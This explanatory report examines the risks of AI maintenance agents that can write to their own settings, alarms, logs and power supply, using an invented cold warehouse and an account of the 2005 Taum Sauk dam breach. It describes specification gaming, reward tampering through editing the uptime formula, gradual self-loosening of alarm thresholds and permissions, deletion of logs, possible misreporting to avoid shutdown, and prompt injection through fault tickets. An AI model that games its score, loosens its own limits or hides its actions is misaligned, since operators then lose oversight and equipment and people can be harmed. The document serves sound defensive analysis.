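# AI maintenance agents that can change their own settings, charging and control loops: risks, incidents and safeguards

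## What a maintenance agent is and what it can change

A maintenance agent is software that uses an AI model to diagnose, schedule, repair or adjust equipment, and that can act without a person ordering each step. Factories, warehouses, power plants and data centres have begun to try such agents on jobs that technicians and control-room operators otherwise do, such as finding a failed part or booking the repair. An agent that can only read data can recommend a new temperature target, but it needs write access, or permission to make changes, to set one. This is a problem because the computers that hold a plant's temperature targets can also hold the agent's permissions, the alarms that call a person, the log of what the agent did and the schedule that keeps its batteries charged.

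### Control loops and the layers of a site

In a cold room, the thermostat's sensor measures the air temperature, say 4 °C. A controller compares that reading with the setpoint, or target value, of 3 °C. Because the room is too warm, the controller starts the compressor, which cools the air. The sensor keeps measuring, and when the reading falls a little below 3 °C, the controller stops the compressor. This repeated cycle is a control loop, and the compressor is its actuator, the part that acts on the physical world.

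The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this arrangement a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, established settings control the equipment without that feedback, and in manual mode people control it entirely. Operational technology means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

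Loops can also be nested. A slow outer loop that tracks the temperature of the stored goods may choose the setpoint for a faster loop that controls the air temperature. Plants usually add AI as an outer loop. The AI picks setpoints, and an ordinary controller reaches and holds them equally accurately whether they are good or bad.

Engineers commonly sort a site's equipment into levels using the Purdue model. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in several countries. The last column gives examples for a cold warehouse.

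| Level | What sits there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, compressor motors |
| 1, local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically, often programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | The cold room's temperature controller |
| 2, local supervisory | Screens and software for watching and adjusting one process | The refrigeration screen and its alarms |
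| 3, site-wide supervisory | Systems that cover much or all of the site | Robot fleet manager, database of past readings |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Ordinary company IT | Orders, purchasing, staff rosters |

According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that has left the OT network. A maintenance agent does not fit neatly into that division. TechTarget notes that an agent may need asset histories, spare-part stocks, technician schedules and machine status before it can recommend a sensible repair. If the agent can also carry out the repair it recommends, a single program has access to both staff schedules and physical equipment such as compressors.

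### Fixed automation, learned controllers and LLM agents

The cold room's thermostat is fixed automation. An engineer wrote its rule, and the same reading in the same state produces the same output. Anyone with the program can work out in advance everything the thermostat might do.

A learned controller is a control program that learned its rule for acting from data or in simulation, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. Its outputs are numbers. In trials that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, each action was a list of twelve values for setpoints and on-off switches. Engineers can set a minimum and a maximum for each number before the controller runs, but they generally cannot tell from reading the trained program why it produced a particular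 number, or be sure what number it will produce in conditions that the training left out.

An LLM agent uses a large language model to make decisions and call software tools. The model outputs text, some of which asks other programs to act, such as by fetching a reading, changing a setpoint or opening a work order. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same request can produce different answers. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes an LLM agent at a real air-handling plant in South Korea. In one diagnosis trial, two of the agent's twelve tool calls asked for entries that did not exist in the plant's knowledge base. These errors had no effect because the tools could only read data. If the tools could also write, a mistaken name could cause the agent to change a real setting.

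The form of an agent's output therefore affects safety fairly directly. A learned controller that outputs only two valve positions cannot edit its own alarm limits, whatever it has learned. An LLM agent with a general file-editing tool can edit its own limits if its account permits it, even if nobody planned that use.

### Four kinds of write access

The most familiar kind is write access to the process, including setpoints, valve positions, fan speeds and defrost times. Joo and Kim gave their agents this kind in live runs on the same plant, which dries and conditions air for a test chamber. A single piece of code checked every command and accepted only settings listed for that run, within set ranges. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. This was a small number of runs at one test plant, but it shows that an agent can do useful control work with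 write access to the process alone.

Access to the agent's own configuration is a separate kind of access. Configuration means the stored settings that determine how a system behaves. For an agent, these include its permissions, its standing instructions and the thresholds at which an alarm calls in a person. An agent uses this access when it responds to a run of false alarms by raising the threshold from 5 °C to 8 °C.

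An agent may also be able to change its record, meaning the logs of what it did and the measures its owners use to judge it. It might delete duplicate log entries to save space, or change a downtime report so that stoppages shorter than ten minutes no longer count. It may also be able to change its supply of charging, electrical power and computing. For example, an agent that divides server capacity among several programs, including itself, can change how much computing it gets.

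Self-affecting access is write access to anything that limits, measures, instructs or powers the agent. This includes its configuration, records and power supply. An agent may have a harmless reason to use this access, such as raising an alarm threshold because a sensor is noisy, and a technician might well do the same. But the equipment responds to a changed threshold in the same way whoever changed it. NIST lists unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds, altered configuration settings and false information to operators among the incidents an operational technology (OT) system may face.

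Changing a setpoint often affects more than the process it controls. Suppose the cold room's alarm sounds when the air is 2 °C above the setpoint. Raising the setpoint from 3 °C to 4.5 °C then raises the alarm threshold from 5 °C to 6.5 °C, although nobody has touched the alarm. Or suppose the owners score the agent on the hours that the room spends within 1 °C of its setpoint. On a day when the room is stuck at 6 °C, the agent could get a perfect score by changing the setpoint to 6 °C, without cooling the room. A plainer case is the setpoint for the room that houses the agent's own server, which may shut down if it overheats. So a designer cannot classify a setting by its name, and has to find out what else in the system uses it.

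### Why operators grant it, and how far they had gone by late 2026

One reason to let an agent change settings itself is that some control tasks need faster or more regular responses than people can manage, which is why plants have automatic controllers. Other tasks are slow enough for people but tire them out. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of a distillation tower adjusted two valves roughly every 15 minutes, or some 96 times a day. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a six-month period in which a learned controller recommended valve positions and the operators typed in the ones they accepted. This arrangement may improve the decisions, but operators still have to enter the changes by hand.

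Staff shortages add to this pressure. In Honeywell's (2026) announcement of an AI assistant for control rooms, the head of its process-automation business refers to "the massive knowledge transfer of a retiring workforce".

The evidence on energy savings is better, though uneven. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at its two trial sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. It also mentions the much-repeated 40% cut in Google's cooling energy, which later researchers criticised because the claim lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. The lower figures are safer for planning.

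By late 2026, learned controllers had the most direct control over equipment. After the trial period at Yokkaichi, the controller operated the two valves itself. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption the following year. Control Global reports that it has now operated for more than four years, using about 40% less steam than under manual control. All of those figures come from the two companies. Learned controllers also act directly at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In the building trials, the agent only set targets for the existing controllers, and it handed control back when it had no safe action available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes those trials as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

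LLM products mostly advise or coordinate. In March 2026, Honeywell launched an assistant that uses language models to warn operators of coming trouble and leaves the response to them (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, April 2026). Honeywell claims that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. The release gives no count of false or missed warnings, so it is hard to say how useful that lead time is.

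In October 2026, Schneider Electric (2026) announced three industrial agents with the chip company NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE. One monitors control systems, one handles cybersecurity and one manages energy use. The companies say the monitoring agent "recommends or initiates corrective actions" and then verifies that the action worked. A buyer should ask whether the agent recommends actions or initiates them, because the two need quite different permissions. A buyer should also ask whether the agent logs the results of its own checks, since it would then be helping to write the record of its own repairs. The release does not list what the agents may write to. Its example of real use is the Chilean paper producer CMPC, which has run Schneider's monitoring system for three years, but the agents are only a possible next step there. A month later, Schneider Electric described a separate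 design with Amazon's cloud division, in which existing factory systems keep the time-critical control.

Researchers have given agents more direct control than vendors have. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLM agents read sensors and adjusted actuators in real time to hold an industrial temperature steady. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) compares designs in which agents directly command a factory's modules and reroute production around a fault. Such control does not seem typical of industry. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) found that most manufacturing applications were limited to supervisory work such as task sequencing and fault detection, and TechTarget reports that production use remains limited, partly because companies cannot yet prove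 that agents work reliably.

Systems that act directly have tended to have few outputs, while people have usually taken the actions when a system is widely connected. Products that "initiate" actions would be both widely connected and able to act directly, and that combination has the shortest track record.

### An invented warehouse

A chilled warehouse can serve for worked numbers. It is invented, and its figures are round ones.

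The cold store holds food that must stay between 0 °C and 5 °C. A PLC runs the temperature loop with a setpoint of 3 °C, and the alarm sounds at 2 °C above the setpoint. If the refrigeration stops, the air warms by about 1 °C an hour. At full load the refrigeration draws 90 kW.

Forty robots move the goods. Each has a 5 kWh lithium-ion battery and draws an average of 0.5 kW while working, so a full battery lasts ten hours. The charging room has ten 5 kW chargers. When all forty robots are working, they use 20 kW in total, which four chargers can supply if charging is spread evenly. The other six are for the rush at shift changes. Each battery has a battery management system (BMS), the electronics that measure the cells and disconnect the battery when voltage, current or temperature leaves the permitted range.

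Lighting, conveyors and computers take another 20 kW. Refrigeration, chargers and the rest can together demand 90 + 50 + 20 = 160 kW. The grid connection supplies only 150 kW, so something has to stagger the loads.

The maintenance agent does that job. It is an LLM agent on a server in the building. The server draws 1 kW and has a 4 kWh backup battery in the charging room, enough for four hours. The agent diagnoses faults in the robots and the refrigeration, books repairs, orders parts, plans the charging and shifts cooling towards hours when electricity is cheap. It also sends robots with cameras to inspect equipment, so what it can see of the site depends partly on how much charge they have. Two technicians work by day, and one is on call at night.

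The installer gives the agent a single engineering account on the first day because separate accounts would delay the start. Each permission on the account had a reason that seemed fair at the time.

| Kind of access | What the agent can write | The installer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Cold-store setpoint, anywhere from −5 °C to 15 °C; defrost times; robot tasks | Cheaper cooling, quicker repairs |
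| Own configuration | Alarm thresholds; its own permission list; its standing instructions | Fewer false alarms, no waiting for an administrator |
| Record | Log entries, which it can add, edit or delete; the formula for its monthly uptime score | Tidier logs, corrections after sensor faults |
| Supply | Charging schedule; voltage, current and temperature limits in each BMS; charging-room power budget; backup battery; its share of the server | One program to balance all the loads |

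The cold-store setpoint is in the first row, but in this building changing it also changes the temperature at which the alarm sounds. If the setpoint were 15 °C, the highest value the account allows, the alarm would not sound until the air around the food reached 17 °C.

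## How access to its own settings and loops leads an agent to do harm

An agent with the warehouse's engineering account could do damage in six main ways. It could act on a false sensor reading, raise its score while neglecting what the score is meant to measure, or loosen its own limits a little at a time. It could also lose or alter the record of its work, follow instructions planted in text it reads, or repeat one mistake on every robot.

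An agent no more capable than today's could do any of these without intending harm. Planted instructions do require a hostile person, although an out-of-date note can have much the same effect. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have tested agents on misleading readings, and there are documented cases of AI systems gaming a measure or a rule. The argument that gradual loosening and fleet-wide errors are risks is based mostly on arithmetic and on experience with older automation.

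### Acting on a false sensor reading

A drifting sensor is harder to catch than a dead one, which is fairly easy to notice because its readings stop. The drifting sensor's readings move away from the true value so slowly that each one looks plausible beside the one before.

A control loop can hide the drift completely. Suppose the cold store's thermometer starts to read too low, and the error grows by 0.1 °C a day. The controller keeps the reading at 3 °C, so the air warms by 0.1 °C a day. After 20 days the air is at 5 °C, the upper limit for the food, but the screen still shows 3 °C. The alarm uses the same thermometer, so it stays silent as long as the loop holds the reading at 3 °C.

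A maintenance agent can make this worse. If it is 20 °C outside, the temperature difference across the walls has shrunk from 17 °C to 15 °C, and about 12% less heat leaks in, so the refrigeration uses less electricity while the recorded temperature stays on target. An agent whose job includes cutting the power bill could record this as a saving and attribute it to the last setting it changed. An unexplained saving is one of the better early signs of a drifting thermometer, and a technician can check the thermometer against a hand-held one in minutes.

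The Swedish research institute RISE ran a test of this kind in a simulated sawmill. AI agents had to monitor a timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits while a humidity sensor gradually became inaccurate. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics trade paper, reported in November 2026 that none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged and no alarm went off. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said that an agent's tools determine both how good it is, by limiting what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by limiting what it can do.

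The article omits the models' names, the number of runs and the exact limits on the agents. It also does not specify whether the agents had a second source of information that would have exposed the drift. Without one, a human operator might have missed it too. The test is good evidence that agents can miss a drifting sensor, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they will.

RISE is working on ways to label industrial data with what a sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable there. A reading of 50 degrees may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, is funding the project until April 2029, and its *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists trials in real pilot environments among the project's plans. The labels should help with readings that make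 no sense for their location, but they would do little for the cold store, where 3 °C is the most reasonable value the thermometer could show.

Catching that fault requires comparing the thermometer's readings with another source. The simplest is a second thermometer, preferably of a different make so that the two are less likely to drift together. Another is a physics-based prediction from the rest of the building's data. *Physics-Informed Detection of Faulty Sensors in Smart Buildings*, by Lutz, Nothstine and Thomas, describes an automated method of this kind that needs no extra hardware, and its use on 76 temperature, humidity and air-quality sensors at the University of Virginia.

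Some tests do give agents a second source of evidence. In the factory simulation of *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, some faults produced no fault signal, so the agents had to notice a pattern of failed inspections, confirm it with the quality inspector, trace it to one assembly module and send the work to another. The researchers ran each of nine challenges ten times, but their averages cover only the successful runs and so don't measure how often the agents recovered.

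Designers often add a check between the agent's decision and the equipment. *OperAItor* (2026), a test framework built around a simulated acetone plant, compares five arrangements: no check, a second language model acting as judge, a simulation of the plant, and fixed rules with or without a forecast of the consequences. When no agent responds to the faults, 18 scenarios end in a plant stop, at an estimated cost of $399,000, so there is a case for letting an agent intervene.

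A check that relies on the same false reading as the agent can approve the agent's wrong action. *From Detection to Action* proposes a simulation that tests each response before the plant carries it out. The simulation starts from the current process values and the fault that the agents have diagnosed. If it finds no safe plan in time, the safety system takes over. But if a sensor has drifted and the agents have not diagnosed it, the simulation would start from the false reading, and a plan could pass every test and still be unsafe in the real plant.

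### Satisfying the measure instead of the purpose

Owners usually judge an agent by something they can count. A warehouse manager who wants goods to move reliably asks the agent to maximise uptime, the share of hours in which the equipment is available, because reliability is hard to score. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent that maximises uptime by switching off security updates, because updates require restarts. The guidance calls this specification gaming, which means that the agent meets the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

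The gain from skipping updates can be tiny. Suppose each of the 40 robots needs one update a month with a 20-minute restart. That is about 13 robot-hours out of the 28,800 in a 30-day month, so skipping every update raises the score by 0.05 percentage points. A program that only maximises the score will still skip them, because the score doesn't count the faults and security holes that the updates would have fixed.

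*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a forum essay on AI goals, connects this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Uptime may have tracked the quality of maintenance well enough when technicians were trying to do good maintenance and someone else calculated the uptime. It becomes a less reliable measure when a program searches for anything that raises it.

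Unlike a crude optimiser, an LLM agent has been trained on a great deal of text about maintenance and can usually explain, if asked, why robots need updates. The argument may therefore apply less strongly to LLM agents, but knowing what people want does not guarantee that an agent will act on it.

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym-booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to specification gaming in a notice the next day. A closer parallel appears in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Some models asked to make a program run faster interfered with the code that timed it. These cases involve software, not plant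 equipment, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often maintenance agents do it.

The warning sign is a score that improves while what it is meant to measure does not. At the warehouse, overdue updates would reach 40 after one month and 80 after two, while uptime would be higher than ever. Somebody has to count the overdue updates separately, from a source that the agent cannot edit.

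### Changing the world or changing the measurement

An agent that skips updates at least keeps the robots running. If it can also edit the scoring formula, it could raise the score without doing any work on the robots. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, examines when an agent that maximises a reward has an incentive to interfere with the process that produces the reward.

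Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the state of the world at each future step, and R₁, R₂ for the scoring formula installed at that step. A standard reward-maximising agent picks the plan with the highest total

R₁(S₁) + R₂(S₂) + R₃(S₃) + …

The agent can raise this total by improving the states, which is what its owner wants, or by changing the formulas. If its actions can affect the formulas, it has no mathematical reason to prefer improving the states.

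For example, a robot with a worn wheel might stop 20 times a week for eight minutes each time. That adds up to 160 minutes, so its uptime is 98.4%. A one-hour repair at the start of the week would end the stoppages. The agent could instead edit the uptime formula to ignore stoppages shorter than ten minutes.

| Plan | Score under the formula installed that week | Score under today's formula |
|---|---|---|
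| Do nothing | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Repair the wheel | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Edit the formula, skip the repair | 100% | 98.4% |

An agent that bases its choice on the middle column edits the formula. After that, repairing the wheel would only lower its score, because the hour-long repair still counts as downtime.

Everitt and his co-authors propose that the agent judge every future state by the formula in force today, R₀, as in the last column, and maximise R₀(S₁) + R₀(S₂) + R₀(S₃) + …. The agent then gains nothing by editing the formula, so it repairs the wheel. But if it foresees that a new formula would redirect its later actions, it has a reason to stop its owners from changing the formula. To avoid this, they propose an agent that ignores this redirection when it plans, and so has no reason to cause or prevent a change to the formula.

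Judging by today's formula does not protect its input data. The agent could leave the formula alone and mark the stopped robot as "available". To address this, the paper suggests scoring the agent's best estimate of the real situation, based on everything it has observed, instead of the raw signal. An agent that had falsified the robot's status would still have evidence that the robot is standing in an aisle. This works only if the agent's model of the world is accurate and the formula refers to the right thing in it.

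This theory describes idealised agents that pursue a stated objective. An LLM agent has a written instruction and habits from its training, and nobody can open it and replace the formula it maximises, if it maximises one at all. The assumption that an agent cannot tamper with the formula or the data behind it if its actions cannot reach them does apply to any kind of agent. Even then, the agent could skip the updates, because doing so requires only that the formula be incomplete.

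### Loosening its own limits a little at a time

An agent may weaken an alarm through changes that each look reasonable. For example, a bearing in the cold store's compressor might begin to fail and warm by 0.5 °C a day. The agent reads its temperature once a day. The readings vary randomly around the true trend with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so about two in three fall within 2 °C of it.

When the compressor was new, an engineer set the alarm at 6 °C above the normal temperature, which is three standard deviations of 2 °C each. A healthy bearing would set it off about once in two years. The failing bearing's average temperature rises 0.5 °C a day, so it reaches the alarm level on day 12. Chance variation will probably trigger the alarm slightly sooner, with even odds of a first alarm by day 9.

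Now suppose the agent resets the alarm every morning to the mean plus three standard deviations of the last seven readings. On a healthy machine, this rule gives nearly the same limit. On day 12, the calculation is as follows.

1. The last seven readings come from days 5 to 11. Their middle day is day 8, so their mean is about 8 × 0.5 = 4 °C above normal. The bearing is already at 6 °C, so the mean lags it by 2 °C.
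2. The readings vary by chance, which contributes 2² = 4 to their variance (the square of the standard deviation). They also climb by 3 °C over the week, which contributes about 1.17. The standard deviation is therefore √5.17, or about 2.27 °C.
3. The new limit is 4 + 3 × 2.27 = 10.8 °C above normal.

The limit is thus 4.8 °C above the bearing's actual temperature, and the same sum gives the same gap on every later day.

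| Day | Bearing, average above normal | Fixed limit | Limit reset daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 °C | 6 °C | 8.8 °C |
| 12 | 6 °C | 6 °C | 10.8 °C |
| 20 | 10 °C | 6 °C | 14.8 °C |
| 40 | 20 °C | 6 °C | 24.8 °C |

The noise matters less than one might expect. If a bearing warms steadily by r degrees a day, the mean lags by 4r, but the climb alone adds 3 × 2.16r, or about 6.5r, to the limit. Once the rise has lasted a week, the limit stays above the average temperature however fast the bearing warms, because faster warming also raises the limit faster.

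The daily alarm would still sound on about one day in 20, because seven readings give only a rough estimate of the spread and a high reading would sometimes coincide with a low limit. The odds are the same on day 40 as on day 12, so the alarm carries almost no information about how hot the bearing has become. The next day's reading would usually fall back under the limit, making the alarm look false. The high reading would also enter the following week's calculation and raise the limit further.

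The bearing example is a hypothetical calculation, and a spreadsheet with the same rule would fail in the same way. An agent, however, can adopt such a rule by itself, perhaps after a technician complains about false alarms. Moving limits can be useful, because a compressor runs hotter in summer and a limit that isn't adjusted for this will cause false alarms until people ignore them, but harm comes from letting the moving limit replace the fixed one.

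Live trials show that an agent can reach its limits in the ordinary course of a task. At the South Korean air-handling plant, Joo and Kim gave their agent a goal without telling it which setpoint it could change or how far. It learned both from the safety layer's refusals. One task was to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C acceptable. Each degree on the supply-air setpoint warms the chamber by about 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the safety layer allowed a total change of 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by roughly 0.5 °C. The agent reached the 3 °C limit in the first temperature run.

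The agent could not edit the ceiling. If it could have, changing the 3 to a 4 would have been the simplest way to get the full 0.6 °C, and an agent could do this without bad intent. The 3 °C ceiling is also useful because it limits total change. A rule that only kept each step below half a degree would have allowed a long series of small steps.

Permissions can loosen in the same way. An agent gives itself a permission for one urgent repair, the repair succeeds, and nobody removes the permission. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about organisations that review an agent's permissions only when they first install it. The early sign of loosening, for both thresholds and permissions, is a series of changes in the same direction. A weekly comparison with the values from the day of installation would reveal a pattern that a comparison with the previous day's values would miss.

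### Losing or altering the record

That comparison is possible only if the old values still exist, and an agent with write access to logs can delete them during routine cleanup. Suppose the compressor produces the same message, "bearing temperature above average", on twelve successive days. An agent that removes duplicates keeps only the latest one, so twelve days of steady warming appear in the log as a single warning. An agent that keeps only the seven days of readings its alarm rule needs will delete the earlier readings that show the bearing once ran cooler.

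An agent could also, in principle, deliberately falsify information. The Australian Signals Directorate says that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, but it cites no industrial case. For whoever decides whether a system may run, accidental deletion is probably the more pressing concern, since it requires only an instruction to tidy up and permission to delete.

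A complete log can still be misleading if it attributes actions to the wrong source. The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad permissions that an attacker gains control of. The attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and the company notices late. At the warehouse, an entry by the engineering account may come from the agent, the installer or anyone else with the password.

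A mismatch between two independent counts often reveals the problem. For example, the refrigeration PLC might count 14 compressor starts on a day when the agent's log shows nine. Gaps in the log entry numbers are another sign, provided the agent does not assign the numbers.

### Following instructions planted in text

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in something the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. A maintenance agent reads a lot of text by people its owner has never met, including fault tickets, suppliers' manuals, error messages, and the names and comments attached to sensors. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the tools an agent calls can return text that contains instructions.

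An attacker's gain depends on what the agent can write. If an agent can only draft repair reports, a planted instruction may produce a misleading report. In the warehouse, anyone who can file a ticket may be able to get the agent to change battery limits and alarm thresholds through the engineering account. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone with few. A learned controller that takes in only numbers cannot be attacked through text, but false numbers can still cause it to act wrongly.

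The guidance illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider is not in the group with authority over those logs, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete them, and nothing checks who made the request. The scenario is hypothetical, but the attacker would need no unusual skill.

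Honest text can cause similar trouble when it goes out of date. A technician might write in a ticket, "Ignore high temperature on unit 2 until the fan is replaced." If another technician replaces the fan but forgets to close the ticket, an agent that finds the note months later may suppress a real alarm. A person would probably check the date or ask a colleague.

An action with no visible cause in the equipment is a warning sign. If an agent responds to a ticket about a squeaking conveyor by changing a battery limit, something in the ticket has probably influenced the agent in a way its owner never intended. Reviewers can catch this only if the log records which text the agent read before it acted.

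### Repeating one error across a fleet

Technicians usually work on one machine at a time, which limits how far a mistake spreads. An agent can send a new setting to all 40 robots within seconds. Suppose that after a single motor fault, the agent lowers the maximum motor current on every robot by a third, and the robots can no longer climb the loading ramp with a full pallet. Restoring the setting by hand takes 15 minutes per robot, so restoring all 40 takes ten hours, or five with both day technicians. Meanwhile, chilled food waits outside the cold store.

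This risk can grow even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose one decision in a hundred is wrong. If technicians make 40 separate decisions, one for each robot, they can expect 0.4 faulty robots, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. If an agent makes one decision and copies it to all 40, the expected number is still 0.4, but there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet is faulty at once. A monthly error count averaged over a few good years would not show the difference.

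The calculation assumes that the technicians' errors are independent, which makes the technicians look more reliable than they are. Forty people with the same faulty manual will make the same mistake. But they will make it more slowly than an agent would, so the first few robots to stall on the ramp would warn them before they reached the rest. Charging settings carry an additional danger, since an identical change can make all the robots draw power at the same moment.

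Several agents may not differ from one another as much as several people would. A second agent reviewing the first one's changes may well misread the same manual in the same way if both run on the same model. Agents also pass errors on. In another hypothetical scenario, from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small planning fault leads one agent to invent an output, later agents accept it as true, and the failure spreads through the system. Measured rates of fleet-wide errors by LLM agents seem to be missing from the literature. The stronger evidence comes from conventional software, where distributing one bad change everywhere has caused large outages.

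The clearest early sign of a harmful change is that two or three machines develop the same new fault soon after the change. The owner gets this warning only if the other machines have not yet received the change. If one command reaches all 40 robots in a fleet in the same second, the owner first learns of the problem when the whole fleet stops.

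## Accidents and outages caused by automation with write access

Several of these failures have already happened with simpler automation. In Missouri in 2005 and in Massachusetts in 2018, automatic controls acted on false readings and caused physical damage. Neither accident involved AI. Ordinary software caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. AI coding agents were involved in two more recent cases, an interruption at the same business in December 2025 and the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026. Both happened in computing operations, not industrial plants.

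### Taum Sauk, 2005: pumping on a false water level

The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and generates electricity by letting it run back down. The reservoir had no spillway, so it would overflow if the pumps didn't stop in time.

Operators at a remote control centre started the pumps. A PLC could stop them, which is about as little write access as a controller can have. The PLC was supposed to stop one pump at a displayed water level of 1,592 feet above sea level and the other at 1,594 feet.

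The displayed level came from pressure sensors deep in the water. The more water there is above a sensor, the higher the pressure, so if the sensor moves up by a foot, its reading falls by a foot although the water has not dropped. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent panel's report for the US energy regulator FERC, explains how the sensors moved. In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks. To avoid piercing the new liner, engineers did not bolt the sensors' protective pipes to the wall. Currents from the pumps later pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upward.

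Staff noticed the error in late September 2005, when two employees found the water within four inches of the top of the wall while the controls showed 1,596 feet. They dropped one sensor that disagreed with the others from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. In early October, after seeing that the pipes had moved, staff lowered the shut-off levels by two feet, in the words of an internal message, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". These fixed corrections would work only if the error stayed the same size, but the pipes were still loose and could move again.

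By 13 December there were two further signs. A pressure gauge in the power station, which had closely matched the reservoir sensors the previous winter, read 4.2 feet higher than they did. The gauge was less precise and needed correction while the pumps ran, but both readings that day were taken when the water was nearly still. Later, with both pumps running, the displayed level stayed flat for 12 minutes, when the water should have risen about two feet. The panel thought the sensors were most likely rising as fast as the water. A simple rule that the level must rise while the pumps run would probably have caught this.

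The PLC stopped the first pump at 4:39 the next morning. At 5:15 an operator stopped the other by hand, following an instruction to do so just before the automatic limit. The operator relied on the same false reading as the PLC, and the panel's analysis suggests that water had reached the lowest part of the wall about eight minutes earlier.

The reservoir also had backup probes. Water touching them completed an electrical circuit, which could stop the pumps regardless of the displayed level. The table gives heights relative to the lowest point of the wall, calculated from the panel's figures. A foot is about 30 cm.

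| Level | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Water level on the screen when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Automatic stop for the second pump | 3.0 feet below |
| Upper backup probe as first installed | 0.8 feet below |
| Upper backup probe according to the plant's drawings | 0.1 feet below |
| Upper backup probe as investigators found it | 0.6 to 0.7 feet above |
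| Actual water level, estimated | 0.4 to 0.7 feet above |

The probes worked when staff tested them in 2004 and in tests after the accident. Those tests showed that a wet probe would stop a pump, but not that water would reach the probe before overflowing the wall. At that stage one pump raised the water by a foot in about 15 minutes, so a probe at the original height would have stopped the pump roughly ten minutes before the overflow began.

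Two changes had weakened the backup. At first, either of two probes could stop the pumps, but staff changed the program so that both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. Someone also raised the probes. According to an internal message from October 2005, staff had chosen the heights so that ordinary waves would not cause "nuisance trips". The FERC panel found no document showing when or why the probes reached their final height. Employees later told the Missouri Highway Patrol that the probes had been so high that the water never touched them, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). The Southeast Missourian reported the state utility regulator's finding that a plant manager and a contractor had moved them about a year before the collapse.

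Managers could have closed the plant two months earlier. The Southeast Missourian reported that on 7 October the plant's superintendent e-mailed at least ten colleagues to warn that the broken gauges could cause an overflow. A vice-president who received the message later said that he and other managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough. The company also broke FERC rules by not telling the regulator about the gauges. It had a financial reason to keep the reservoir full, because every foot of water could generate profitable electricity. The superintendent told investigators that he felt pressure from his bosses after he lowered the level slightly. Nobody was on site at night to check the water.

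The overflow washed out a section of the dam about 720 feet wide at the top, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain, knocking a house off its foundation and injuring three of the children inside, according to the engineering magazine ENR. The company later put its clean-up costs at $40 million.

Hendron and colleagues blamed the collapse on the loose sensors, misplaced probes, lack of visual checks, missing spillway and a normal water level only a foot below the top of the wall. They noted that the people who made key decisions about the new system did not know the height of the wall's lowest point to within a foot. A spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the collapse even if every instrument had been wrong. The state regulator called the accident a management failure. That seems fair, because staff had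 found and reported the error, but the plant kept running on corrections that nobody had shown to be large enough.

### Merrimack Valley, 2018: regulators connected to an abandoned pipe

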